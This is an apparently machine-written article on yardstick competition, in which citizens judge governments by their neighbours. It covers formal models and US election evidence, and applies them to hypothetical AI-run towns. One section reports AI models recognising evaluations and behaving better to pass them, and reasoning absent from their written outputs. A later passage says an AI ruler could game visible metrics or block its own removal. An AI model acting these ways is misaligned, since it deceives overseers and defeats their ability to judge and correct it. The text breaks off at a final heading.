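# Yardstick competition between governments as a way to judge AI rulers

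## What it means to judge a government by its neighbours

Yardstick competition is rivalry among governments that arises because citizens, or a higher authority, judge each government by the results of the others. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s, first for employees and regulated firms and then for governments, and have since studied it mostly in local taxation. The theory holds that people who cannot tell what governing should cost may still notice that their own government costs more than a neighbouring one. If AI systems came to make the main decisions for towns or countries, few residents could follow how those systems reached them, and comparing one such place with another might be one of the few checks left.

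Suppose a household's local tax bill rises by a tenth, from 2,000 to 2,200 a year, while the schools, roads and rubbish collection stay the same. The mayor blames fuel prices and wages, which may be true, but the mayor may also have given a padded contract to a friend. The household can see its bill and that its bins are emptied, but it doesn't know what emptying them should cost. It can, however, look at the next town, which is about the same size and provides the same services. If the bill there rose by 9 per cent, the mayor's explanation is more believable, whereas a rise of only 1 per cent would give the household reason to doubt it.

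### Hidden information and common shocks

Economists call the household's predicament an agency problem, which arises when one party hands a task to another that has different interests and knows more about the work. Here citizens hand the task to a ruler, who knows more than they do about the costs, the ruler's effort and the ruler's motives. Anything the ruler takes beyond the true cost of the services is a rent, whether in cash, jobs for friends or slack. The ruler's type, which citizens cannot see directly, is either good (serves citizens) or bad (takes from them when possible).

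A rise in fuel prices is a common shock: a change in costs or conditions that hits several jurisdictions at once and is not the ruler's doing. Comparison works by cancelling common shocks. Write each town's tax as the sum of a common cost, a local cost and a rent, and subtract the tax of town B from that of town A:

tax A − tax B = (local cost A − local cost B) + (rent A − rent B)

The common cost cancels out in the comparison, so the household doesn't need to know it. Town B is the benchmark, meaning the jurisdiction or average with which citizens compare their own jurisdiction.

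Local costs differ, since a town in the hills pays more to clear snow, and subtracting a neighbour's bill brings in that neighbour's local costs too. If the common cost has variance C, and each town's local cost varies independently with variance L, then a household looking only at its own bill faces noise with variance C + L. Subtracting one neighbour's bill leaves 2L, which is lower only if C is larger than L. Subtracting the average of n neighbours' bills leaves L(1 + 1/n), so more neighbours help.

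The other difficulty is worse, because adding more neighbours does not solve it. The subtraction leaves only the difference in rents. If both mayors skim the same amount, that difference is zero and both look honest. A comparison can therefore show that a ruler is worse than the neighbours, but not that any of them is good. It is most informative when the places have similar circumstances but different rulers. This is a problem for judging AI systems, since the same system could govern many places.

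The household might instead compare this year's bill with last year's. Salmon (2013), in *How significant is yardstick competition among governments?*, objects that changes over time also depend on outside forces that voters neither know nor control. Without a neighbour for comparison, voters would have to rely on what interest groups told them. Those groups would represent farmers, for example, but not people who simply want the economy to grow, because only some interests organise. A government in a closed country would then court the farmers and neglect growth, since voters could not credit its efforts to promote growth.

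### From employees to governments

The logic of judging a government by its neighbours comes from the economics of pay. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström argued that an employer should let one worker's pay depend on the output of others only when their output gives information about the conditions that the worker faced. In his account, competition is useful only for this information and has no value in itself. If two salespeople work in unrelated markets, ranking them against each other just makes each one's pay depend partly on the other's luck.

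Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) applied this to regulated local monopolies such as hospitals. A regulator who reimburses each firm for its own reported costs gives it no reason to cut them. Shleifer's regulator instead pays each firm based on the average cost of the other firms. A firm's own cost then doesn't affect the price it receives, so it keeps whatever it saves. If the firms are alike, each one chooses the efficient amount of cost-cutting. For the scheme to work, the firms must be similar, or the regulator must be able to correct for their differences. The firms must also not collude, and the regulator must be willing to let a high-cost firm lose money.

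Pierre Salmon, an economist at the University of Burgundy, applied the idea to governments in 1987. His *Horizontal competition in multilevel governmental settings* (2013) explains that he drew on the theory of tournaments, contests in which an employer rewards rank rather than output. Salmon's version involves no contract. Voters who find that neighbouring governments do better become somewhat less inclined to support the incumbent, and the incumbent knows this. The voters don't have to coordinate. Yardstick voting means rewarding or punishing incumbents for their relative results. Yardstick competition begins when incumbents respond to such voting, or to the fear of it. One response is tax mimicking, in which a government sets its taxes in reaction to those of its neighbours, though governments also do this for other reasons.

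Salmon was thinking of the discipline effect, the gain to citizens when a bad ruler behaves better in order to stay in office. Later theorists, following a 1995 model by Timothy Besley and Anne Case, added a selection effect, the gain when citizens identify bad rulers and replace them. The two effects can conflict. When bad rulers act like good ones, which is called pooling, citizens cannot tell them apart by their record. Salmon remains wary of sorting politicians into good and bad, because most are neither wholly good nor wholly bad, their situation usually explains their conduct better than their character does, and voters often judge parties rather than individuals. That caution seems fair for human politicians but probably less so for an AI ruler, whose dispositions come from training and are shared by every copy its developer installs.

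### Limits without visible rivalry

Most voters pay no attention to taxes in the next town. Sceptics take this as evidence against yardstick competition, and one survey they cite found that only 21 per cent of respondents were well informed about how their school district's taxes and spending compared with those of other districts in the county. Salmon replies that a fifth of the electorate is more than enough when an election is close, and that a published ranking spares voters most of the work of comparing governments.

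His more interesting reply is an idea he calls latent competition. Nobody notices when a neighbouring town raises its property tax by 1 per cent, but people would notice if one town doubled or tripled its tax while the others kept theirs the same. Mayors know this, so they never propose such an increase. Comparison therefore limits what rulers can do even when no voter is comparing and no government appears to be competing.

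In Salmon's model, the tightness of the limits depends on how much support a ruler would lose over a given gap in performance and how much loss the ruler can bear. He draws the relation between gap and lost support as an S-shaped curve. Small gaps go mostly unseen. As the gap grows, word spreads and support falls fast, and then the curve flattens because everyone who would be angered already has been. A mayor facing a close election and an attentive press can tolerate only a small gap. The tolerable gap is wider where news from outside is scarce or the ruler is secure. If the curve flattens before it reaches the loss the ruler can bear, comparison imposes no limit.

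The argument is plausible but hard to test. Strong latent competition would produce quiet, similar governments, but so would towns facing the same costs where nobody cared. Salmon concedes that statistical studies have had only small differences between neighbours to examine, so nobody really knows how voters would react to large ones.

### Leaving, voting and ranking from above

People often confuse yardstick competition with competition for residents. In 1956 the American economist Charles Tiebout described households choosing among towns with different taxes and services, and moving to the one that suited them. If there are many towns, and people are fully informed and free to move, they get the local services they want without any politics. The economist Albert Hirschman later called this kind of leaving "exit", as opposed to "voice", which is staying and complaining.

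Exit and comparison both depend on news from elsewhere, which people use either to choose where to live or to judge their own government. A family that moves for better schools shows what it likes, but little about whether either mayor is honest. People who will never move can still compare, even with a country that would not admit them. Exit can even help a bad ruler. Salmon describes how the policies of James Curley, a mayor of Boston, drove richer residents of English descent out of the city and so left him with a friendlier electorate. Moving is also expensive, and those who cannot afford it bear the loss and have to press for change where they are.

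A central authority can compare governments instead of voters doing it. In China, higher-level leaders promote provincial and local officials partly on how their territory has performed against others. Economists who have studied the system think it works there in part because the provinces are fairly self-contained and similar to one another, which makes the ranking meaningful. This structure is more like Shleifer's regulator than an election, and it serves whatever goals the people at the top have. Salmon points out that the Nazi leadership used rivalry among subordinates to advance mass murder. If a national government, or the company that built the AI system, ranked a set of AI-run towns, residents would benefit only to the extent that the ranker shared their goals.

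### Why an AI ruler may be unauditable

An AI-run jurisdiction is a territory or community where an AI system makes the main governing decisions. None exists yet, apart from simulations and a few small trials. Comparing a human government with its neighbours supplements other checks, such as auditors reading its files, courts demanding reasons, and officials testifying. A ruler is unauditable if citizens and their experts cannot check its decisions by examining the reasoning behind them. Whether an AI ruler would be unauditable depends on how well people can read what it writes, test how it behaves, or look inside it.

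Lindsey (2026), writing for the group at the AI company Anthropic that studies the internal workings of its models, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that as models improve, more of their thinking is missing from their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Even if an AI mayor published full minutes of its deliberations, they might omit whatever settled the matter.

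Testing has a different weakness, which is that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. In Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for conduct its developers did not intend, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour fell to zero. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post by researchers at Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still lists as a limitation that models may know they are being evaluated more often than the company believes. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

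The Sonnet case also shows that looking inside a model can work, since a tool for doing so rescued the test. Lindsey reports that his team has moved away from seeking a full account of a model's workings, which proved difficult, towards tools that could help with safety within 18 months. Some of these already help with monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The DeepMind researchers had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier.

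*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing unintended aims. The three reviewers work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. They had only the company's own report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it redacted nothing. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. That reason would not apply to a system able to govern a country, which would be much more capable.

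More access did not settle the question either. METR saw confidential material for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A law could force disclosure, but it could not remove the ambiguity METR described in much of this evidence, which had several plausible readings even for the specialists who saw all of it.

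### Visible results and the power to act on them

Comparison avoids these obstacles because it does not require people to understand a ruler's reasoning. Salmon distinguishes policy outcomes, such as growth or pupils' attainment, from policy instruments, such as research subsidies. Voters who know less than their government can judge the instruments only through the outcomes. Residents of an AI-run town could do the same with water quality, waiting times and tax bills, but the results would have to be visible and honestly measured. Any ruler who knows which figures people look at can game the comparison, which means improving its standing without improving what the comparison is meant to measure.

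Residents who saw that they had fallen behind the next town would also need some way to remove or correct their ruler. Salmon, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, notes that voters' comparisons discipline incumbents only if elections are fair and regular and the losers step down, and that in a working democracy the losers do so because refusing would set off a rebellion. Autocrats need some public support too, and Salmon counts the fall of the Iron Curtain as a case of people judging their rulers by the countries next door. But the harder a ruler is to remove, the larger the gap between neighbours has to grow before the comparison has any effect. For an AI ruler, the counterpart of an election would be a procedure that let people overrule, retrain or replace the system and that the system could not block.

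## What formal models say comparison can and cannot reveal

A ruler who charges more than neighbouring rulers may be dishonest or may have had bad luck. How strongly citizens should suspect dishonesty depends on how closely the rulers' costs move together, how common dishonest rulers are, and how rulers behave once they expect to be compared. Economists have modelled these conditions explicitly. In most of their models, comparison helps citizens recognise bad rulers, but the models differ on whether it leaves citizens better off.

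### Reading a tax bill when costs are hidden

*Incumbent Behavior* (Besley and Case, 1992) sets out the model that most later work starts from and tests it on the re-election of US governors. Each jurisdiction provides one public service of fixed quality and pays for it out of taxes. Voters know the usual cost, c, but only the ruler sees the shock, θ, that moves the cost up or down. A good ruler charges the true cost, c + θ. A bad ruler charges c + θ + X, where X is a rent of fixed size. Voters see the tax and decide whether to keep the ruler for a second and final term or bring in a newcomer. The newcomer is good with probability p, the same probability voters initially assigned to the incumbent.

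Take the household whose bill rose from 2,000 to 2,200, and suppose that a bad ruler takes 150. Either the ruler is good and costs rose by 200, or the ruler is bad and costs rose by 50. Let a rise of 50 be three times as likely as a rise of 200, and let p be 0.7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives

chance that the ruler is good = (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3) ≈ 0.44

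The incumbent in this situation is honest with probability 0.44, and a newcomer would be honest with probability 0.7, so the household should vote for the newcomer. It will often vote against an honest incumbent, but it has no better information.

Voters in the model keep a ruler only if they think the ruler is at least as likely to be good as a newcomer. This condition holds when the honest explanation of the tax bill is at least as likely as the dishonest one. Besley and Case assume that the honest explanation becomes steadily less likely relative to the dishonest one as the tax rises. Voters therefore remove any ruler whose tax exceeds a single threshold.

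When a neighbour's costs rise and fall exactly with those at home, voters can also compare the two taxes. If the home tax has risen further above its usual level than the neighbour's, the home ruler must be bad and the neighbour's ruler good. If the two have risen equally, the rulers are either both good or both bad, and voters fall back on the threshold.

Let p be the chance that a ruler is good, and F the chance that costs are low enough for a bad ruler to hide the rent by keeping the tax under the threshold. Without comparison, the probability that the incumbent is bad and wins re-election is (1 − p)F. With comparison, a bad incumbent wins only if the neighbour's ruler is bad too, so the probability is (1 − p)²F. If p is 0.7 and F is 0.5, it falls from 0.15 to 0.045, and a bad ruler's chance of re-election falls from 50 per cent to 15 per cent. Comparison also helps some good rulers, because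 an honest ruler who had to raise taxes sharply is cleared of suspicion if a dishonest neighbour raised them even more.

The second formula keeps F unchanged, which isn't quite right, because two equal tax rises are themselves evidence about the rulers. When p is 0.7, a pair of good rulers (probability 0.49) is much more common than a pair of bad ones (0.09), so a careful voter who saw a match would tolerate a higher tax than before. More bad rulers would then be re-elected. But even if voters re-elected both rulers after every match, the probability of keeping a bad one would be 0.09, still below 0.15.

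Perfectly matched costs are a special case. When costs are only partly linked, a low tax next door suggests that costs at home were probably low too, which lowers the threshold at home, and a high tax next door raises it. When costs are independent, the probability of the neighbour's tax appears in both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule and cancels, so the household learns nothing about its own ruler from even a large gap between the two towns' bills.

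### When rulers expect the comparison

In a second version of the model, bad rulers choose how much to take, up to a maximum of X. They always take X in the second term, since no election follows it. In the first term, they may take less to reach the second.

Suppose the maximum is 150 and a bad ruler values money next term at 80 per cent of money now. A second term is then worth 120, so holding back is worthwhile as long as the ruler can still take at least 30 this term. The table shows what happens to three such rulers, with different true costs, when a low-tax neighbour lowers the threshold from 2,150 to 2,100.

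| True cost | Tax and rent, threshold 2,150 | Tax and rent, threshold 2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,980 | 2,130, of which 150 is rent | 2,100, of which 120 is rent |
| 2,050 | 2,150, of which 100 is rent | 2,100, of which 50 is rent |
| 2,100 | 2,150, of which 50 is rent | 2,250, of which 150 is rent |

The first two take less than before. The third cannot take anything and stay under the new threshold, so this ruler gives up on re-election, takes the full 150 and leaves. Besley and Case call the effect of comparison on taxes double-edged for this reason. Voters remove bad rulers more often on average, but some residents pay more before that happens. The economists think residents may still gain overall, because the rulers who give up also reveal that they are bad.

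Besley and Case show that a neighbour's low tax lowers the threshold when rulers don't respond to voters, but they only assume that it does so when rulers do respond. In that case, the low tax might come from an honest ruler with low costs or from a dishonest one who has cut the tax to stay in office, and the two imply different things about costs at home. Writing down the voters' beliefs in full becomes very complicated, so Besley and Case assume that the needed conditions hold and study what follows.

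### A bad ruler who pretends that costs are high

In *Fiscal restraints and voter welfare*, Besley and Smart (2007) centre their model on the conflict between discipline and selection. Besley's London School of Economics lecture slides, *Political Agency and Public Finance*, give the version with two jurisdictions.

In this model, the cost of each unit of public services is either high or low, and only the ruler knows which. A good ruler picks the combination of taxes and services that is best for residents at that cost. A bad ruler facing low costs can either take as much as possible at once and lose the election, or present the budget that a good ruler would present if costs were high and keep the difference between the claimed cost and the real one. A bad ruler facing high costs gains nothing by copying a good one, so he or she takes as much as possible and loses the election.

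The "high-cost budget" below is the budget a good ruler presents when costs are high. The slides describe it as high spending, which is a little confusing, because in the model's formulas a good ruler facing high unit costs cuts services so much that total spending falls. Residents notice that they get less for each unit of tax.

With a single jurisdiction, and high and low costs equally likely, voters learn nothing from a high-cost budget about whether their ruler is good. Half of good rulers present one because their costs are high, and half of bad rulers present one because their costs are low and they are pretending. Because of this pooling, voters who initially thought the ruler was good with probability 0.7 still think so, and they re-elect.

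Now let there be a neighbour. Costs in the two places match with probability 0.9, each ruler is good with probability 0.7, and every bad ruler with low costs pretends. Suppose that voters see a high-cost budget at home and a low-cost budget next door. Only a good ruler with low costs would present the low-cost one, so costs next door must be low. If the home ruler is honest, costs at home must be high, and such a mismatch happens only one time in ten. If the home ruler is pretending, costs at home are low as well, which happens nine times in ten. So

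chance that the home ruler is good = (0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21

Suppose instead that both places present high-cost budgets. If the home ruler is good, home costs are high. The neighbour will then present a high-cost budget either as a good ruler with high costs (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) or as a bad ruler with low costs (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03), which makes 0.66 in all. If the home ruler is bad and pretending, home costs are low, and the same two routes have probabilities 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, or 0.34 in all. So

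chance that the home ruler is good = (0.7 × 0.66) / (0.7 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.34) ≈ 0.82

The match has improved the ruler's reputation. But if only three rulers in ten are good, the two totals swap places, and

chance that the home ruler is good = (0.3 × 0.34) / (0.3 × 0.34 + 0.7 × 0.66) ≈ 0.18

| What voters see | Belief if 70% of rulers are good | Belief if 30% of rulers are good |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost budget at home, no neighbour to compare | 0.70 | 0.30 |
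| High-cost budget at home, low-cost budget next door | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| High-cost budgets in both places | 0.82 | 0.18 |

If the home ruler does worse than a neighbouring ruler, that is bad news about the home ruler whether or not most rulers are honest. If the two perform alike, the match is good news only where most rulers are honest. Where most are not, it is bad news, because two pretenders are a likelier explanation than two honest rulers with high costs. So voters cannot interpret a match without some idea of how common honest rulers are. They can't learn this by comparing the two places, so they need other evidence, such as past scandals or what they know about how people come to power.

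### When comparison harms citizens

Whether this information leaves residents better off depends on how bad rulers respond to it. When 70 per cent of rulers are good, voters re-elect after a match, so pretending can still work, but less often. Voters catch a pretender whenever the neighbour is a good ruler with low costs, which happens 63 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.7). If pretending is still worthwhile at those odds, bad rulers show as much restraint as before, and the chance that next term's ruler is good rises from about 80 per cent to 86 per cent.

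The case where 30 per cent of rulers are good works differently. If every low-cost bad ruler pretended, voters who saw a match would put the chance that their own ruler is good at 0.18, below the 0.3 for a newcomer, and would remove the incumbent, so pretending would be pointless. But if nobody pretended, a high-cost budget would prove that a ruler was honest, and bad rulers would gain by pretending. The result is what economists call a hybrid equilibrium, in which some low-cost bad rulers pretend and voters re-elect after a match only some of the time. With the numbers above, about 69 per cent of low-cost bad rulers pretend, down from all of them when voters could not compare. The other 31 per cent take everything immediately. In return, the chance of a good ruler next term rises from about 40 per cent to 45 per cent.

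To see whether this is a good trade, suppose restraining one bad ruler is worth 60 to residents this term, and having a good ruler instead of a bad one is worth 100 next term. Averaged over all possible situations, residents lose 6.6 from weaker restraint with comparison and gain 4.9 from better selection, so comparison harms them overall. If restraining a bad ruler were worth only 40, the loss would be 4.4 and comparison would help slightly.

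The general condition in the lecture has the same shape. Inducing one more bad ruler to hold back, instead of taking everything and leaving, is good for voters if

value of restraint now > discount factor × chance that a replacement is good × value of a good ruler over a bad one

The discount factor is the weight that people give to next term compared with this one. When good rulers are very rare, the right-hand side is close to zero, because voters who remove a bad ruler nearly always get another. They have then given up restraint and gained almost nothing. Comparison also reduces restraint more in this case. In the example, the share of low-cost bad rulers who pretend falls towards one in nine as the share of good rulers shrinks towards zero.

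The LSE paper gives two cut-offs for the share of good rulers, both below one half. Comparison harms voters when the share is below the lower cut-off and helps them when it is above the upper one. The cut-offs depend on how much rulers can take and how closely costs match between governments, so the model alone can't set them for a real country.

Besley and Smart (2002), in *Does Tax Competition Raise Voter Welfare?*, found that competition between governments is most likely to help voters when politicians are probably benevolent, and most likely to harm them when politicians are probably self-serving. This reverses a familiar argument for competition, whose keenest supporters have usually been economists who see governments as self-serving.

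In the same model, telling voters the true cost of services before the election has the same two effects as comparison: bad rulers pretend less and take more, and voters catch them more often. Only information that improves the pool of candidates before they take office is an unambiguous gain. In *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, Scott Ashworth and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita use several models of elections to argue that politicians change their policies when voters become better informed or more rational. The new policies may be worse, or may reveal less about the politicians, so better-informed voters are not necessarily better off.

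The harmful case requires good rulers to be in the minority, which is when the hybrid equilibrium arises. Lockwood (2005) argues in *A Note on the Hybrid Equilibrium in the Besley-Smart Model* that this kind of equilibrium can break down. Good rulers lose some elections in it because voters cannot tell them from pretenders, yet they do nothing to distinguish themselves. A pretender's gain is proportional to the amount of services in the budget it copies, so a good ruler with high costs could cut services to just below the level at which copying is worthwhile. Voters would see that no bad ruler would choose such a budget, and would re-elect the good one.

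Lockwood shows that for some parameter values, and possibly for all those at which the hybrid equilibrium exists, good rulers who care about the next term would cut services just to look honest. Bad rulers then stop pretending. Residents can tell the two types apart without comparing their ruler with a neighbouring one, but they lose the services that good rulers cut. Lockwood's analysis covers one jurisdiction, so it doesn't overturn the result for two. But it means the harm from comparison depends partly on good rulers being unable or unwilling to prove themselves in some other way.

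### A model in which comparison cannot hurt

*Yardstick Competition and Political Agency Problems* (Belleflamme and Hindriks, 2002) finds less harm in comparison, but also less benefit. In its model, a bad ruler wants to channel money to a special interest group, such as a construction firm. The ruler can hand over cash, which voters see, or commission a public project that enriches the firm. Voters cannot be sure whether the project was worth building, because valuable projects sometimes fail and worthless ones sometimes turn out well. The model assumes that a worthless project costs residents more than the firm gains from it, so residents would rather pay the firm directly.

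In this setting, the wish for re-election causes the waste. A ruler with a good reputation to protect has a strong reason to disguise a gift as a bridge, but only if the ruler cares about the next election.

Comparison makes it harder for bad rulers to pass off worthless projects as valuable. Suppose that valuable projects succeed 80 per cent of the time and worthless ones 40 per cent, and that 70 per cent of rulers are good. Good rulers build only valuable projects, while bad rulers build either kind. If the home ruler builds a project that succeeds, and conditions next door are unrelated to those at home, voters' belief that their ruler is good falls from 0.70 to 0.61, because bad rulers build more often than good ones. If instead the value of projects in the two places matches with probability 0.9, and the neighbour decided not to build, belief falls to 0.30. Voters infer that the neighbour's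 project was worthless, so the one at home probably was too, despite succeeding. If the neighbour also built successfully, belief falls only to 0.67.

Bad rulers can foresee this. Belleflamme and Hindriks show that the more closely the two places resemble each other, the better a ruler's initial reputation has to be before the ruler can safely build worthless projects regardless of the neighbour. If the two places match perfectly, doing so is never safe. They also find that a strategy of building worthless projects only when the neighbour's situation provides cover cannot last.

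The less encouraging finding is that comparison does not make fully efficient government more likely unless the neighbour's circumstances perfectly match those at home. If every ruler, good or bad, built only valuable projects, voters would have no reason to think worse of a ruler for building something. A bad ruler could then build a worthless project without losing reputation, and would do so, which means universal good behaviour cannot last. Comparison with a neighbour doesn't prevent this, because when all rulers behave alike, voters learn nothing from differences between them. With a perfect match, however, a project that the neighbour has declined to build must also be worthless at home, so building it shows voters that the ruler is bad.

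Rulers of both types may also fail in the opposite way, by refusing to build even valuable projects for fear that voters will see any project as a favour to a friend. In the model, comparison neither reduces this problem nor makes it worse, because both types are again doing the same thing.

Belleflamme and Hindriks say that extra information cannot hurt voters in their model because catching bad rulers and improving their behaviour go together. A ruler whom voters are likely to catch gains less from disguise and turns to cheaper, more visible transfers or to good behaviour. That seems right within the model, but their propositions are only about which patterns of behaviour can occur. Unlike Besley and Smart, they don't add up residents' gains and losses over the two terms. They also assume that politicians know each other's type and the value of each other's projects, and that voters re-elect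 a ruler with a probability equal to their belief that the ruler is good, instead of comparing the ruler with a challenger. They describe their findings as inconclusive.

### How tax competition changes what taxes reveal

Governments that voters compare often also compete for capital, which investors move elsewhere if a country taxes it heavily. Advocates of decentralisation tend to list this tax competition and comparison by voters together as two ways of restraining governments. In *Exit and Voice*, Bordignon (2015) finds that when both are present, they tend to pull rulers' behaviour in opposite directions.

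The model is close to Besley and Smart's. A bad ruler facing good conditions can either take the maximum now or pretend that conditions are bad. The model assumes that conditions in the two places are always the same and that more than half of rulers are good. A pretender always wins re-election without comparison, but with comparison wins only if the neighbour's ruler is also bad. Suppose 60 per cent of rulers are good and, without comparison, pretending is worthwhile for a bad ruler who values next term at 30 per cent or more of this term. With comparison, a pretender has only a 40 per cent chance of winning, so the threshold rises to 75 per cent (0.3 divided by 0.4). Fewer bad rulers are that patient, so more of them take everything at once and reveal themselves.

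Tax competition usually does the reverse. Suppose a bad ruler could take 100 by grabbing everything or 30 while pretending to be good. Pretending is worthwhile if the ruler values money taken next term at 70 per cent or more of money taken now. If capital becomes mobile, the most the ruler can grab falls to 60 and the amount available while pretending falls to 25, so the threshold drops to about 58 per cent. More bad rulers then pretend, their tax rates look like those of good rulers, and voters learn less by comparing rates.

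If the gain from pretending had fallen to 15 instead of 25, the required figure would instead have risen to 75 per cent. This happens when good governments respond to capital flight by cutting services heavily, because a pretender's gain is proportional to the budget the good government would have chosen. In around 500 simulations, Bordignon found that bad rulers pretended less under tax competition only when residents were willing to accept very deep cuts to services. He expects more pretending in practice, since public spending in rich countries is hard to cut. The argument is reasonable, although it rests on a simplified model of an economy rather than observations of real governments.

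Besley and Smart had concluded the opposite, that stronger tax competition makes bad rulers reveal themselves more. In *Exit and Voice. Yardstick Versus Fiscal Competition Across Governments* (2007), an earlier version of the same work, Bordignon traces the difference to one assumption. Besley and Smart fix the maximum that a ruler can grab, whatever happens to capital. In the numbers above, that would keep the maximum at 100 while the gain from pretending fell to 25, so the required figure would rise from 70 to 75 per cent and fewer rulers would pretend. Bordignon has the better case on this point. He finds the assumption implausible because the main reason for wanting tax competition is that it limits what a bad government can take.

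His conclusions about residents' welfare are more cautious. If comparison doesn't change how rulers behave, it can only help, because voters catch some pretenders they would otherwise have kept. If it leads rulers to stop pretending, it could leave residents better or worse off. He also thinks the two kinds of competition may complement each other, because comparison is most useful against rulers who pretend, while a limit on what rulers can grab is most useful against those who don't.

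*Economic Integration and Political Accountability* (Sand-Zantman, 2000) draws a related distinction between two kinds of link between countries. Countries may face the same shocks, which allows comparison, or their policies may affect each other. If a neighbour undercuts a government's taxes, that government has worse results for a reason that is neither a common shock nor its own fault, but a voter who simply compares the two governments will still blame that government.

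### Which assumptions matter most

Much of the disagreement between the models comes from different assumptions about what a bad ruler does after giving up on re-election. In Besley and Smart's model, the ruler takes as much as it can, and comparison is dangerous because it makes the ruler give up sooner. In Belleflamme and Hindriks's model, the ruler stops hiding gifts inside wasteful projects, which can benefit residents. A real ruler could do either. The danger is greater where a ruler can do a lot of damage between giving up and leaving office, and smaller where courts, budget rules or a short notice period limit that damage.

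LSE reports that a legal limit on the size of government reduces the most a ruler can take, which gives bad rulers more reason to hold back and pretend to be good. Voters then learn less about their rulers, but they are still better off with the limit if the share of good rulers is below some level. The limit therefore helps most where few rulers are honest, which is also where comparison is most likely to do harm.

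The source of replacements matters almost as much. Besley and Case, Besley and Smart, and Bordignon all draw the newcomer from the same pool as the incumbent, so exposing a bad ruler achieves little in their models when good ones are scarce. If voters could draw replacements from a better pool, exposure would be worth more and the harmful range would shrink. The models also draw each ruler's type independently of the neighbour's, an assumption that would fail for two towns governed by copies of the same AI system.

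Another simplification is to assume that the places being compared differ only by luck. *Yardstick Competition Under Fiscal and Administrative Asymmetries* (Cortese, 2026) studies governments with different costs and finds that those differences are crucial to how hard governments work, how much they waste on rent-seeking and how well residents do. Voters can allow for the differences they know about, but if they don't know that one place has higher costs, its honest ruler looks the same to them as a ruler who steals in a place with lower costs.

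Voters in most of these models know what good policy is and are unsure only about costs and politicians' character. Kishishita and Yamagishi, in *Contagion of Populist Extremism*, drop that assumption. Their countries choose policies one after another, and voters use other countries' choices to judge both their own politician and which policy is right. Extremism can then spread from one country to the next, because one country's policies change public opinion in another, which affects what politicians there choose.

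## Election records: local taxes and the fate of incumbents

The models assume that voters look at taxes in neighbouring jurisdictions and that rulers know they do. Tax and election records can test both assumptions, but each needs its own evidence, because mayors might copy their neighbours' taxes even if no voters compare them, and voters might make comparisons that mayors don't notice.

### Governors who raised taxes

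Besley and Case tested their model on the governors of the 48 mainland US states, using two sets of tax data. The first gives the state income tax owed by a couple with a 1977 income of 40,000 dollars, and covers 85 elections between 1979 and 1988. The second gives income and sales tax revenue per head, and covers 266 elections between 1962 and 1989. The first reflects politicians' decisions more closely, because revenue also falls in a recession when nobody has changed the law. For both, they measured the two-year change in taxes in each governor's state and the average change in the bordering states.

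They counted governors as defeated if they lost a primary or a general election. They also counted those who could have run again but retired, assuming that most of them expected to lose, and they allowed for the governor's age. Leaving out the retirements only made the estimates less precise.

| Effect on the chance of defeat | Income tax, 85 elections | Income and sales tax, 266 elections |
|---|---|---|
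| Rise in own state's tax | 0.015 (0.008) | 0.025 (0.015) |
| Rise in neighbours' tax | −0.015 (0.009) | −0.023 (0.015) |
| Growth in own state's income | 0.07 (0.81) | −0.51 (0.22) |
| Growth in neighbours' income | −0.46 (0.79) | 0.47 (0.23) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure how far chance might have moved each estimate. Researchers usually want an estimate to be at least about twice its standard error before they rule out a true effect of zero.

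The tax figures are effects per dollar on a score that the statistical model converts into a probability. For a governor who would otherwise have a 30 per cent chance of losing, a tax rise of 10 dollars lifts that chance to about 35 per cent on the income-tax figures and about 39 per cent on the longer series. If the neighbouring states also raise their taxes by 10 dollars, the chance falls back to 30 or 31 per cent. The neighbours' rise offsets the governor's own almost one for one, as the theory of yardstick voting predicts.

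Besley and Case call these effects large and significant, but none of the four tax estimates, as printed, is twice its standard error. In the income-tax data, the effect of a governor's own tax rise could plausibly be anything from zero to double the printed estimate. When they estimated the election results separately from the tax decisions, the effect of neighbours' taxes was clearer in the shorter series (−0.0047, with a standard error of 0.0020) but not in the longer one (−0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0033). The longer series gives stronger evidence that voters compare incomes than that they compare taxes. Governors were safer when incomes in their own state grew and less safe when incomes in neighbouring states grew, and both estimates are just over twice their standard errors.

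All these figures come from the 1992 working paper. In their 1995 article in the *American Economic Review*, Besley and Case use data from 1960 to 1988 and also conclude that the results favour yardstick competition.

Besley and Case argue against migration between states as an explanation, because it would produce the opposite pattern. If residents who disliked a tax rise left, the remaining voters would be more contented and the governor more likely to be re-elected. If a neighbouring state raised its taxes, people who hate taxes would move in and make the governor's re-election less likely.

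The economist Richard Zeckhauser suggested an alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss. Voters may have their own idea of a reasonable tax rise in hard times, perhaps from the national news, and punish any governor who exceeds it. Neighbouring states face similar conditions, so their tax rises would track what voters think reasonable. The statistics would then look the same as if voters were comparing states, even if no voter knew the neighbouring states' taxes. Such voters would still be judging the governor against outside conditions, but not against those taxes.

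### Voters in Flanders, Lombardy and Portugal

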